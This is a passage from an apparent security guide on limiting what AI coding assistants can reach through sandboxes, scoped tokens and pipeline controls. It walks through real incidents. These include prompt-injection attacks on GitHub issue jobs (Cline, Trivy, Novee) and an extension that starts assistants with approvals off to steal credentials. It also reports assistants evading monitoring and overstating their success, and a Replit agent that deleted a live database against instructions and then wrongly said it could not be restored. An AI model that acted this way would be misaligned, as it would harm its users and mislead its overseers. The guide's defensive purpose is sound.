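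Telling the model that a limit exists doesn't create one. In the security tests that included the PyPI upload, the instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The models ran without the cyber safeguards in released products, so a programmer is much less likely to see attacks like these. But any company could make the same mistake of assuming that a connected machine is offline.

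*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of assistants evading monitoring and overstating their success, each in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some assistants also merged code changes without authorisation.

If the assistant should work only in the billing folder, the company should set that limit in the sandbox. An instruction such as "don't touch files outside the billing folder" can also keep the assistant from wasting time on actions the sandbox would block.

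### Checking the boundary and keeping it patched

Sandboxes have flaws too, and Anthropic's documentation mentions several that later versions of Claude Code fixed. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could re-enable retries outside the sandbox after the user had turned them off, because Claude Code did not check whether the project should be able to loosen the user's limit. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy checked a host's name but not the address behind it, so a permitted name could lead to a service on the programmer's own machine.

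Filters that allow or block commands by their text are limited because the text doesn't show everything a command will do. A rule that recognises a command typed directly may miss the same command inside a script. Filters can reduce approval prompts and catch accidents, but a company shouldn't rely on one to contain hostile code.

Wrong settings may be a more common problem than flaws in the sandbox itself. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's search for both in its evaluation transcripts. The company found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources, but it did find various misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox.

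Most wrong settings show up in a short test. On the billing programmer's laptop, an administrator could do the following:

1. Put a dummy key in `~/.ssh` and ask Claude to read it, first with a shell command and then with its file tool. Both attempts should fail.
2. Ask Claude to create a file in the project folder, which should work, and one elsewhere in the home folder, which should not.
3. Ask it to run a command that contacts a permitted host and then one that contacts an unlisted host.
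4. Repeat these attempts from a harmless hook, a local connector and an editor extension written for the purpose.
5. From inside the boundary, try to upload a harmless file to each permitted host using an account that doesn't belong to the company.

If the sandbox runtime can't find its settings file in the usual place, it starts anyway and blocks the whole network. An administrator testing the policy therefore has to try a listed host as well as an unlisted one, because the unlisted host would be blocked even if the policy hadn't loaded. The administrator also has to let Claude run the test commands, because commands typed at Claude Code's `!` prompt usually run outside the built-in sandbox.

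The company should repeat the test after updates and whenever someone adds an exemption. It should also require a version of the assistant that includes the known fixes. Containers are easy to forget because many images pin one version of Claude Code, so programmers who update the copy on their laptops will still use the old one in the container until somebody rebuilds the image.

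## Giving connectors narrow credentials for mail, logs and databases

A sandbox on the laptop cannot confine a remote connector, so the connector's credential and the system that accepts it have to limit what the connector can do.

### The path of a request

Suppose the billing programmer asks which payments failed last night, and the error-log connector is a remote service. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that looks after MCP, divides the work among the assistant, which presents a token, an authorisation server, which issues it, and the connector, which validates it. A request then goes like this:

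1. The programmer signs in to the authorisation server and approves the access. The server issues a token for a list of permissions, called scopes.
2. The assistant sends the token to the connector with every request.
3. The connector checks that the token is genuine, current, meant for this connector and broad enough for the request. It can also apply rules of its own.
4. The connector asks the company's log service for the errors, using a credential that the log service accepts.
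5. The log service checks that credential and returns the errors.

The credential in step 4 often belongs to the connector, in which case the log service can't identify the programmer who made the request. Suppose a contractor is allowed to see only billing logs, but the connector's account can read every log in the company. If the connector doesn't check the contractor's permissions in step 3, the contractor can read payroll errors, and the log service will record an ordinary, valid request.

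Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a service that uses its own broad permissions on behalf of a requester with narrower ones. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system's accounting files, and it overwrote one because a user without that permission had named that file as the output.

The usual way to solve the confused deputy problem is to have the connector act with the requester's rights. Google's connectors for Gmail, Drive and its other office products inherit the user's permissions, so users can't read anything through them that they couldn't open directly. The connector still has far more access than most tasks need.

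It also doesn't protect against hidden instructions. An assistant that follows an instruction planted in a log is itself a confused deputy, because it uses the programmer's rights on behalf of the stranger who wrote the instruction. The token is genuine at every step, so only a narrower token would limit the damage.

Relying on step 3 also means trusting the connector's code. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran automated code analysers on 222 open-source Python connectors and found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 of them (86%). An analyser's warning doesn't prove that anyone could exploit the flaw, but it is a good reason to repeat the important limits in step 5, where the company's own system enforces them.

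### What the MCP rules require

The current version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, dated 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional, so a connector that requires no token still conforms. It says local connectors should take their credentials from the environment, where other programs on the laptop may also be able to read them.

For connectors that use tokens, the strictest rules concern where a token is valid. The assistant must name the connector when it requests a token, and the connector must neither accept nor forward tokens meant for any other service. A hostile connector that collects a programmer's token therefore can't use it at the company's other connectors, as long as those connectors check which service the token was meant for. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog lists the naming requirement in June of that year.

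The July 2026 revision addresses a related mix-up, in which an assistant uses several authorisation servers and a hostile one tries to pass its reply off as another's. If a reply names its issuer, the assistant must now compare that name with the issuer it recorded at the start. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the revision also reinforces that an assistant's own client credentials work only with the authorisation server that issued them.

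The rules are looser about how much access to request. A connector should state the scopes an operation needs, and the assistant should request only those. If the connector states none, the assistant requests every scope on the connector's published list. Under MCP, that list is meant to hold only the minimum, but a careless operator may include every scope the connector supports.

When a later operation needs more access, the assistant requests a new token that covers the old scopes plus the new ones. Tokens therefore tend to gain scopes over time, and the procedure has no step for removing them. If a programmer lets a connector send one message in May, it may still be able to send messages in August. Someone should periodically compare each connector's scopes with its job and make the programmer sign in again if the list has grown.

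The main rule is that a connector should accept only tokens issued for it. An administrator can test this with two test connectors by presenting a token for one to the other, which should refuse it with a 401 error.

### How a broad grant led to the Vercel breach

The MCP rules don't stop a user from granting too much access. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites for other companies, disclosed a breach in which one employee's broad OAuth grant played a central part.

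The grant went to Context.ai, a small AI company whose AI Office Suite had agents that could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel itself was not a customer. In March, an intruder got into Context.ai's cloud environment, and the company stopped the intrusion and shut the environment down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably already taken users' OAuth tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

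Vercel (2026) confirms that the incident began with the compromise of Context.ai. The attacker took over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which often hold database passwords and API keys.

Customers could mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody could read its value back. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* reports that Vercel said at the time it had no evidence that the attacker had read any of these values. The attacker could read variables without that mark, and Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) reports that the sensitive setting was off by default. Vercel has not said how many customers lost data, only that they were a limited subset plus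 a small number of accounts it found later. It closed the incident on 16 October.

One customer reported that OpenAI had warned them on 10 April, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, about a leaked key they kept only on Vercel. If this single account is accurate, at least one stolen key was circulating before customers knew to replace theirs.

Many accounts of the breach also include a browser extension, which neither Vercel nor Context.ai mentions in its statement. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security noticed that a Context.ai extension had disappeared from the Chrome Web Store on 27 March, and used its listing to identify Context.ai as the tool in Vercel's notice. OX Security's *Supply Chain Attack Hits Vercel* (2026) states that the employee installed the extension and that it contained the application ID Vercel had published. But The Hacker News (2026), citing Blasco,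 gives a different ID for the extension's grant, which covered reading Google Drive files. Both IDs begin with the same number, so they probably belong to the same developer account. That connects the extension to Context.ai but doesn't show that the employee used it.

The first step of the attack is also partly inferred. The security company Hudson Rock found that malware stole a Context.ai employee's credentials in February, after the employee looked for cheats for the game Roblox. Trend Micro marks this step as confirmed, but Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* notes that Context.ai had not said how the attacker got in.

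A Workspace administrator could probably have prevented the grant. Google lets administrators restrict services such as Gmail and Drive, so that users can add an app that requests those services only if the company has marked it as trusted. Context.ai says Vercel's settings appear to have allowed the employee's grant. A stronger sign-in would not have made up for permissive settings, because an OAuth token works without the password and can survive a password change, as Trend Micro points out.

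Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* describes the two types that have since replaced the sensitive setting. Nobody can read a Secret after it is saved, but team members with access can read a Config value, including a database password saved that way. The same update retired a policy that forced every new variable to be sensitive.

### Mail: one folder, and drafts without sending

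Google publishes the names of Gmail's permissions. These are the ones a mail connector is most likely to request:

| Permission | What it allows | Does the billing programmer's assistant need it? |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.metadata` | Seeing labels and headers, but not message bodies | Yes, if the subject line of an alert says enough |
| `gmail.readonly` | Reading all messages and settings | Only if it has to read the alerts themselves |
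| `gmail.compose` | Managing drafts and sending mail | No |
| `gmail.send` | Sending mail | No |
| `gmail.modify` | Reading, composing and sending mail | No |

`gmail.metadata` is an underrated choice because it keeps password-reset links out of reach, although some services put one-time codes in the subject line.

Gmail has no permission that covers only one label, and none that allows drafting without also allowing sending. In Microsoft 365, `Mail.ReadWrite` covers drafts, but sending requires `Mail.Send`.

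Gmail has no permission that allows drafting but not sending, so Google's own connector limits what the assistant can do by offering fewer tools. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists nine tools, including one that creates drafts and none that sends. But the connector asks for `gmail.compose`, so the user also grants permission to send. Google could add a sending tool later without requesting a new permission. Someone who stole the token might also be able to send mail by calling Gmail directly, unless Google ties the token to the connector. An administrator can use a test account to check whether the token works outside the connector.

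To give a connector the equivalent of one Gmail folder, the company can create a separate mailbox and set a mail rule that copies billing and build alerts to it. The connector gets `gmail.readonly` for that mailbox and no access to the programmer's own, so it can't read password resets for the programmer's accounts. This would meet the reviewer's condition for allowing the mail connector, and Google would enforce the limit instead of the connector's operator.

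The same method works for logs and databases. If a service has no permission narrow enough, the company can copy the data the connector needs into a smaller store and give the connector access only to that copy.

**Sending mail** is harder to make safe, as the first widely reported malicious connector showed. Postmark is a service that companies use to send mail from their software. In 2025, Koi found that a connector called `postmark-mcp`, on the public JavaScript registry npm, was sending a copy of every message to its author's server. The author had taken the code of Postmark's official connector and published it on npm under the same name. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that put an extra address in the blind-copy field. The mail still reached its recipients, so users had little reason to suspect anything. Postmark says it had no involvement and had not published its connector on npm.

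Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package to 15 September 2025, only two days before the hostile version. That leaves little time for the slow build-up of trust that Koi describes over the 15 earlier, clean versions. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations is also doubtful, because Koi assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each at a different organisation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives about 1,643 downloads in total before the package's removal.

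A narrower token would not have prevented the theft, because a connector that sends mail needs permission to send it. Postmark now lets customers restrict sending to approved network addresses. That helps against a stolen token, but a connector running on the customer's approved machine would pass the check. Nothing between the connector and the mail service checked the recipients. A company could add that check by routing the assistant's mail through a server that refuses outside recipients, or by having the assistant write drafts and letting the programmer review the recipients before sending.

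### Logs: redaction and time windows

Most log services can restrict a reader to certain logs. An administrator can grant `roles/logging.viewAccessor` for a single log view (a filtered part of the stored logs) in Google Cloud, or `logs:FilterLogEvents` for chosen log groups in Amazon's CloudWatch. Neither service has a permission that limits a reader to the last seven days.

The company can set that limit by sending billing errors to a separate store that deletes entries after seven days and giving the connector access only to that store. If the billing service printed a token in an error message, the connector could no longer read it after a week. If the programmer is investigating an older bug, an administrator can grant access to the full logs for an afternoon.

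Sensitive values should be removed before the assistant reads the log, preferably by the billing service, or otherwise by the job that copies errors into the smaller store. CloudWatch can also mask values that match known patterns. Only readers with the `logs:Unmask` permission can then see the originals, so the connector should not have that permission.

A filter between the connector and the assistant is the last chance to remove sensitive data before the assistant reads it. Model Armor, a Google Cloud service, screens connector calls and responses for sensitive data and prompt injection. It is useful for a connector whose source the company can't change, but anyone else with access to the log can still see the unredacted value. Filters also work much better on keys with a recognisable format than on a customer's name in the middle of a sentence.

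An administrator can test all of this by writing a fake access key, card number and customer name to the log, then asking the assistant to show the entry. The name is the most likely of the three to appear in the assistant's reply.

### Databases: read-only copies and restricted views

Suppose the assistant has to count last week's failed payments by type of error. It needs three columns of one table, but a typical database password would let it read and change every customer's details.

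A read-only copy, called a replica, receives changes from the main database and refuses changes from anyone else. A view is a saved query that a user can read like a table without having access to the tables behind it. This example for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, creates a view and an account that can read nothing else of the company's data, assuming that nobody has opened other tables to all accounts:

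```sql
CREATE SCHEMA assistant;

CREATE VIEW assistant.failed_payments AS
  SELECT payment_id, failed_at, error_code
  FROM billing.payments
  WHERE status = 'failed'
    AND failed_at > now() - interval '7 days';

CREATE ROLE billing_assistant LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA assistant TO billing_assistant;
GRANT SELECT ON assistant.failed_payments
  TO billing_assistant;
```

An administrator should grant the connector `SELECT`, the permission to read, on individual tables and avoid the built-in role `pg_read_all_data`, which covers every table. The administrator runs the grant commands on the main database, and the replica copies the resulting permissions. A firewall should let the connector contact only the replica.

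The replica protects against changes, and the view limits what the assistant can read. A replica without the view still exposes every customer record.

Some connectors have their own read-only mode. This is weak protection if the connector only checks whether a query looks like a read, because such a query can call a stored function that changes data. A replica rejects the change however the query is written.

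The view leaves out the full error message because customers can plant instructions in it. For text the assistant has to read, Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* suggests putting each database record inside tags and telling the model never to treat the contents as instructions. This is less reliable than leaving out the column because, as with Microsoft's spotlighting, the model can ignore the tags.

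Some bugs will depend on a column that the view omits. The programmer can look up the affected record themselves, or ask to have the column added to the view if this happens often.

### Whose credential the connector should use

A connector can use the programmer's own token or one from a separate account. The company also has to decide how long the token lasts and where to keep it. Most companies will combine several of the five arrangements below.

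| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal token | The service applies the programmer's own limits | Its records may not distinguish the assistant's actions from the programmer's |
| Separate identity for the assistant | The company can give it fewer rights and switch it off without locking out a person | If several programmers share it, nobody can tell who asked |
| Short-lived token | A stolen copy soon stops working | A thief can do a lot in an hour |
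| Secret manager | Credentials stay out of settings files | Any program that can pass as the connector can fetch them |
| Central gateway | One place to check and record every call | It holds many credentials, so breaking into it is very rewarding |

**Separate identities** are the most useful of these for limiting access, because a token in the programmer's name can rarely be as narrow as an account made for one job. But a separate identity can also be far too broad. For example, a Google service account with domain-wide delegation can act as other people in the company, within the limits an administrator sets. The billing programmer's separate mailbox and `billing_assistant` database account are already separate identities.

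Google requires programs that call its office connectors on a user's behalf to register as AI agents. Administrators can limit each agent in Google's Workspace Studio to named scopes or pause its access to data. This is the right kind of control, but it would be more useful if it covered every coding assistant a company uses.

**Short-lived tokens** often come with a refresh token, a second credential that the assistant exchanges for new access tokens. Without one, users of Google's connectors have to sign in again about every hour. Google treats this as a fault to fix in its instructions, but a programmer who uses mail through the assistant twice a week could reasonably accept the repeated sign-ins.

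**A secret manager** stores credentials centrally and hands them to programs when they start. It would have prevented many of the leaks GitGuardian found in public connector settings files, but it does not reduce the access a credential grants.

**A gateway** sits between the assistants and the company's systems. The laptop holds only a pass to the gateway, which checks each call and adds the real credential. The gateway can also apply limits that the services lack, such as refusing outside mail recipients. Aembit's *Google Workspace MCP Servers* describes a commercial gateway that ties access to both the user and the assistant. A gateway that ignores who is asking becomes a confused deputy for the whole company. Context.ai, like a gateway, held tokens for many people's accounts, and the break-in there shows how much damage the loss of such a store can do.

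MCP also has an optional addition for companies, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, released on 18 June. rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026) explains that this addition lets the company's login system grant access to every approved connector when a programmer signs in. Central control should make programmers less likely to click "Allow All". But they may get connectors they never use, so the company should approve connectors by role.

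A small company can do without a gateway if it uses separate accounts, short-lived tokens and the secret manager its cloud provider already offers. A gateway becomes worth setting up once many teams connect to the same internal systems, particularly if those systems don't offer narrow permissions.

### Comparing tokens by repository-hours

The billing programmer's source-host token covers 40 repositories. Suppose it lasts 90 days. One way to compare it with a narrower token is to multiply the number of repositories by the number of hours:

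- 90 days × 24 hours × 40 repositories = 86,400 repository-hours
- 1 hour × 1 repository = 1 repository-hour

The narrow token is practical on GitHub, where an app can request a one-hour token for chosen repositories.

The measure shows how much unused access a token carries, but not how much harm a thief could do with it. It counts permission to read code the same as permission to change it, and a test project the same as the billing service. It also ignores credentials stored inside a repository, which may give access to other systems, including the pipeline.

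It also treats time and breadth as interchangeable by multiplying hours by repositories. A one-hour token for all 40 repositories scores 40, and a 90-day token for one repository scores 2,160, so the first looks 54 times safer. But copying a repository can take only minutes, and a thief may start at once, as with the GitHub token taken from an Nx contributor's machine. The thief could copy all 40 repositories before the one-hour token expires. To prevent code theft, the company should first reduce the number of repositories each token can reach. A short lifetime matters more for permission to make changes, which a thief could otherwise use for weeks.

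Refresh tokens can make the score meaningless. If the laptop stores a refresh token that works for 90 days, anyone who copies it can keep requesting one-hour tokens for that long, so access to one repository counts as 2,160 repository-hours instead of one. The company should count the time until the programmer has to sign in again.

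## Keeping pipeline secrets and production deployments out of reach

Even a one-hour token for a single repository can be used to change production if a pipeline deploys whatever is pushed to that repository. The pipeline deploys with its own credentials, which often grant more access than any on the programmer's laptop.

### What a pipeline job holds

A pipeline consists of jobs, each of which runs a list of commands on a runner, usually a temporary machine. On GitHub, a workflow file in the repository describes the jobs and the events that start them. A job in the billing service's pipeline might hold:

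- a copy of the source code, sometimes including changes that nobody has reviewed;
- a repository token, which GitHub creates for each job and which may allow it to change code or edit issues;
- secrets, such as the keys that publish packages or deploy to production.

A job that only runs tests needs the code and a read-only token. The release job needs a deployment key as well.

An assistant on a programmer's laptop can use the deployment key without seeing it by pushing to the branch that the pipeline deploys. If it can also edit the workflow file, it can add a job that uses the key for something else.

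Many projects also run an assistant inside a job to sort new issues or review proposed changes. When a stranger opens an issue, the job starts and the assistant reads the stranger's text on the machine that holds the job's credentials. Nobody approves the assistant's actions. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports that thousands of public workflows now use such assistants and that several well-known projects had unsafe settings.

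### Cline: an issue job that shared a cache with the release job

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installs. In December 2025, its maintainers added a job in which Claude read and answered each new issue. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and the job let Claude run shell commands.

The maintainers had restricted the issue job to a token that could read code and write to issues but couldn't change code, and they had given it no publishing keys. However, it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which did hold publishing keys. A cache stores downloaded libraries so that a pipeline doesn't have to fetch them every time. Nothing checked which job had written the cached files, so someone who took control of the issue job could plant files that the release job would later load and run.

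Adnan Khan, the researcher who found the flaw, points out in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) that the nightly keys could also publish Cline's main releases, because VS Code's marketplace and Open VSX tie a key to a publisher rather than to one extension. Cline told him that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, which "helped reduce exposure". That approval can't have helped much against a stolen key, since a thief could upload directly to the marketplace without using Cline's pipeline.

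Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong npm key. The page Cline checked showed no active keys. On 17 February, someone used the key that was still active to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which also installed the AI agent OpenClaw on the user's machine. That version stayed available for about eight hours.

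The rest of the package matched the previous release, and Cline found no malicious code in it, but the attacker could have published anything. It isn't certain that the key leaked through the issue job. Khan saw signs in late January that someone had tampered with the cache, and calls the issue job the most obvious way in.

Cline has removed its AI issue jobs and stopped using caches in any job that holds publishing credentials. It also replaced its permanent npm keys with short-lived ones. When it replaces a credential, it now checks that the old one no longer works, which would have caught the mistake in February.

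### Trivy: a stolen token and an extension that started other assistants

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking public repositories through their pipelines. It described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. Cohen (2026) concludes in *Hackerbot-Claw* that a person chose the targets and made the main decisions, while a language model did most of the work. One reason for this conclusion is that the account's activity fell into four working sessions.

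Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets and says the attacker ran code in at least four, though the same article elsewhere says six. Most of the attacks relied on a known mistake in using a GitHub trigger that lets a job handle an outsider's proposed change with the repository's own permissions. This is safe if the job only adds a comment or a label, but these jobs also ran code from the proposed change. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, warned in an alert reposted by Openwall (2026) that many attacked workflows also failed to check who had started them.

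The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security. One step of a job in its workflow file ran outsiders' code, despite a comment in the file to the contrary. The job held a token with rights across Aqua's open-source organisation. Nineteen minutes after the job ran, the attacker used this token to push a change directly to Trivy's main branch. They later made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a malicious Trivy extension for VS Code on Open VSX.

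OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) records the extension as a compromised copy of the official one. When a programmer opened a project, the extension looked for five coding assistants, including Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. It started any it found with approval prompts switched off and told them to collect credentials and send them out. One version was supposed to upload the results to a new repository under the programmer's own GitHub account. Neither Cohen nor Robert (2026) found a public repository of that kind, so the theft may not have worked on anyone.

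The assistants did not check whether the programmer or another program had started them. Using an assistant gave the attacker no access that the extension lacked, but it let them replace recognisable malware with a page of English instructions, which a scanner is less likely to flag. Administrators can disable Claude Code's no-approval mode with the managed setting `disableBypassPermissionsMode`. Keeping credentials out of the extension's reach, for example with a container, protects against the attack whether it uses malware or an assistant.

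One of the seven targets used Claude to review proposed changes. The attacker replaced the project's instruction file twice, and Claude recognised and refused the instructions both times. Cohen calls this the only control in the campaign that stopped an attack as it ran. Two refusals are encouraging but are weak evidence that Claude would refuse the next attempt. Sharma notes that the job also limited Claude to a few commands for reading changes and posting comments, so it couldn't have pushed code even if it had obeyed.

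Trivy was attacked again because Aqua Security, like Cline, did not disable all its old credentials. Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the company replaced its credentials on 1 March but left some that still worked. On 19 March, an attacker used them to publish a malicious version of Trivy and change the code behind 76 of the 77 version tags of `trivy-action`, the step that runs Trivy in other organisations' pipelines.

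A tag is a name such as "0.34.0" that the repository's owner can move to different code. The attacker moved the tags, so pipelines that referred to the step by tag ran the attacker's code without any change to their own files. That code collected the pipeline's secrets and then ran the normal scan, so the results looked right. Pipelines that pinned the step to a full commit hash were safe from the moved tags.

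Aqua says there is no sign that the attack reached its commercial products. It builds them outside GitHub, with separate pipelines, secrets and signing systems, and reviews each Trivy release before adding it to them. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the stolen tokens had no permissions on those systems.

### Novee: the assistants' makers had the same problem

In August 2026, Elad Meged of the security company Novee showed that the makers of the assistants had made mistakes similar to those at Cline and Trivy. An issue from an account with no special rights could reach secrets in repositories belonging to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Because these repositories used the assistants' default configurations (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*), careless settings may not be the only cause of such exposures.

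The next table draws on Witts's *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (2026) and Arent's notes on Meged's talk.

| Vendor | Missing boundary | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code approved commands and web addresses as safe without checking everything they could do | Removed general shell access, then closed the routes by which data could leave |
| Google | Gemini CLI hid secrets from the assistant's process but left them readable in the process that started it | Redesigned which folders and tools Gemini CLI trusts in automated runs |
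| OpenAI | Two runs of Codex shared a folder, so the run that read the issue could leave instructions for the one that held a token | Split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the code, made the sandbox read-only and protected the instruction file |

Anthropic needed three rounds of fixes over about three months. After the first, Claude Code could still read files outside the project, and Anthropic replied that it had never meant the limit to project files as a security barrier. Meged then showed that the files Claude Code could read included the job's secrets. Microsoft (2026) separately found that Claude Code's GitHub step could expose secrets when it processed text from outsiders. Keeping those secrets off the runner would have been safer than trying to block every way of reading them.

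Google's advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), gave the Gemini CLI flaws the maximum severity of 10. Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* explains that automated runs now ignore a folder's settings until someone explicitly marks the folder as trusted. As a result, some existing pipelines will stop loading their settings. Before marking a folder as trusted to get a pipeline working again, a team should check whether outsiders can change that folder.

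OpenAI's original design is the most instructive because it was fairly careful. The run that read the issue had no tools, and a fixed check confirmed its answer before the second run used the token. But the check didn't cover the files left in the shared folder.

### A two-job design

Suppose the company publishes a small library that customers use to call the billing service, and customers report problems by opening issues. An assistant could sort these issues without exposing any important credential:

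1. The first job reads the issue. It has a read-only token and no secrets, and it asks a model to choose `bug`, `question` or `feature`.
2. The second job runs on a new machine with a token that can edit issues. It receives only the chosen label, checks it against the list and applies it. It uses no model.

The second job could look like this on GitHub:

```yaml
apply-label:
  needs: classify
  runs-on: ubuntu-latest
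  permissions:
    issues: write
  steps:
    - env:
        GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
        GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
        ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
        LABEL: ${{ needs.classify.outputs.label }}
      run: |
        case "$LABEL" in
          bug|question|feature) ;;
          *) LABEL="needs-a-person" ;;
        esac
        gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL"
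```

The `case` block replaces any unexpected answer with `needs-a-person`. The label arrives as an environment variable because GitHub would otherwise paste it into the script before the shell reads the script, and part of the label could then run as a command. GitHub also puts the issue's text on this machine, but nothing in the job reads it.

The "no secrets" rule is slightly hard to apply to the first job, because calling a model usually requires a key. The company can keep the key in a small service outside the pipeline that accepts the issue's text and returns the model's answer. Someone who took over the first job could use the service for a few minutes but couldn't copy the key. A simpler option is a key that works only for this job and has a low spending limit.

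The first job must not have access to anything worth stealing, because the fixed list of labels would not protect a secret. Four possible results can carry two bits of information, so an attacker who controlled the choice could learn a 128-bit key from the labels on 64 issues. Meged's last attack on Claude Code similarly revealed a secret one character at a time through a public counter.

| Attack | Does the design stop it? |
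|---|---|
| The issue tells the model to reveal a deployment key | Yes, because the first job has no such key |
| The first job returns a command instead of a label | Yes, because the second job rejects it |
| The first job leaves an instruction file for the second, as in OpenAI's case | Yes, as long as the jobs share no files |
| An attacker steals the first job's token to edit other issues | Yes, because the token is read-only |
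| The first job plants files in a cache, as in Cline's case | No, if any job with secrets loads that cache |
| Someone changes the code behind a tag that the second job uses, as in Trivy's case | No, unless the job pins the code to a commit hash |
| The issue persuades the model to choose the wrong label | No |

The read-only token matters because an attacker can misuse even the permission to edit issues. Tenki (2026) describes a demonstration against Claude Code's GitHub step in which a stolen token could change a trusted user's issue just before a more powerful job read it. GMO Flatt Security, which studied Anthropic's own issue job, found that one mode also failed to check whether a human user had started the job. Restricting who can start a job is still worthwhile, but a trusted person may start one that reads a stranger's text.

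To prevent the cache attack, jobs with secrets should download fresh copies of their libraries and check them against recorded hashes. This might add a few minutes to each release. The company could also use a separate repository to handle issues, since GitHub gives each repository its own cache.

With the wrong label, a report of a serious flaw could end up among the questions and go unread for a week. Labels can also start other jobs. For example, Datadog Security Labs recommends running certain privileged jobs only after someone with write access applies a label to show that they have reviewed the change. If an assistant can apply the same label, a stranger may be able to forge that review. The labels in the second job's list should therefore never authorise anything.

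Splitting the work into two jobs is not enough if the first can pass arbitrary text to the second. SecurityWeek reports that Novee scanned for pipelines in which output from a low-privilege job reached a high-privilege one, and flagged 654 repositories. Novee confirmed that attackers could fully exploit more than 300 of them. The scan was not limited to pipelines with AI assistants.

The design suits sorting much better than code review, because a useful review can't be reduced to one of three labels. The first job can instead write the review as plain text, and the second can post it as a comment without interpreting it. The comment might still falsely describe the change as safe, so it should never count as an approval. If the assistant has to write a fix, the first job can save the proposed change as a file for a programmer to inspect.

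To test the design, an administrator can make the first job return a word that isn't on the list and check that the issue gets the `needs-a-person` label. They can then have the first job try to edit an issue, which should fail. They can also have it save a harmless marker file to the cache. If the file appears in a release job, the two jobs still share a cache.

### Limits on release

The two-job design does not restrict an assistant that can push code from a laptop. The company needs limits in the source host and the cloud account to stop that assistant from releasing a change on its own.

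Protected branches block direct pushes. Every change has to go through a pull request, pass the tests and get someone's approval. The company should require a named reviewer to approve changes to workflow files, because anyone who can edit them can change what the pipeline does with its secrets.

Exceptions can make branch protection useless. According to Cohen, the attacker's pushes to Trivy's main branch bypassed its protection, so the stolen token evidently had permission to bypass it. On GitHub, administrators can bypass the classic branch protection rules by default. The rules should also apply to administrators and automated accounts.

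**Approval should come from a second person**, not the programmer who asked the assistant for the change. If the assistant opens a pull request under its own account, that programmer may be able to approve it without anyone else being involved. For releases, GitHub can store the deployment secrets in an "environment" and withhold them from a job until a named reviewer approves. An optional setting prevents the person who started the release from approving it.

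This approval has to cover every credential that can publish. Cline's left out the nightly keys, and Nx had none for its editor extension.

With **short-lived deployment credentials**, the pipeline doesn't need to store a permanent key. The source host gives each job a signed statement of its repository, branch and environment. If the statement matches the company's rule, the cloud provider issues a credential that might last 15 minutes. The rule should specify the repository, branch and environment, because a rule that names only the organisation would let a job in any of its repositories deploy the billing service.

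Giving credentials a short lifetime doesn't help if the attacker is already inside the release job. The code that attackers put in `trivy-action` read secrets from the runner's memory and could have sent out a newly issued credential within seconds. The malicious library in the Nx case also came from a genuine pipeline that attackers had taken over.

Production can run in a **separate cloud account** where neither the programmer nor an assistant can change anything with the programmer's everyday login. To repair production by hand, the programmer can request a temporary role and use it in a terminal where no assistant is running.

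With these limits, the billing programmer's assistant writes a fix on a new branch, and the pipeline tests it without access to secrets. A colleague reads the change and merges it. The release job then waits for a second person to approve it, obtains its temporary credential and deploys.

The usual complaint about requiring approval for every release is that it is too slow for a team that releases 20 times a day. People who have to approve that many releases will probably stop reading them, much as Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission request. The team could count code review as approval for routine releases and require separate approval only when a release changes a database's structure, deletes data or alters the pipeline. A company with one programmer has no second person to approve releases, but it can still protect the branch, use short-lived credentials and keep production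 in a separate account.

### When assistants deleted production data

Release controls apply only to changes that go through the pipeline. In three well-known cases, an assistant deleted production data directly, and no outside attacker was involved.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI agent. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it not to make any changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but the restore worked. Only his written instruction had separated the agent's development work from the live data. Replit responded by giving applications separate development and production databases, and said it would add a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes.

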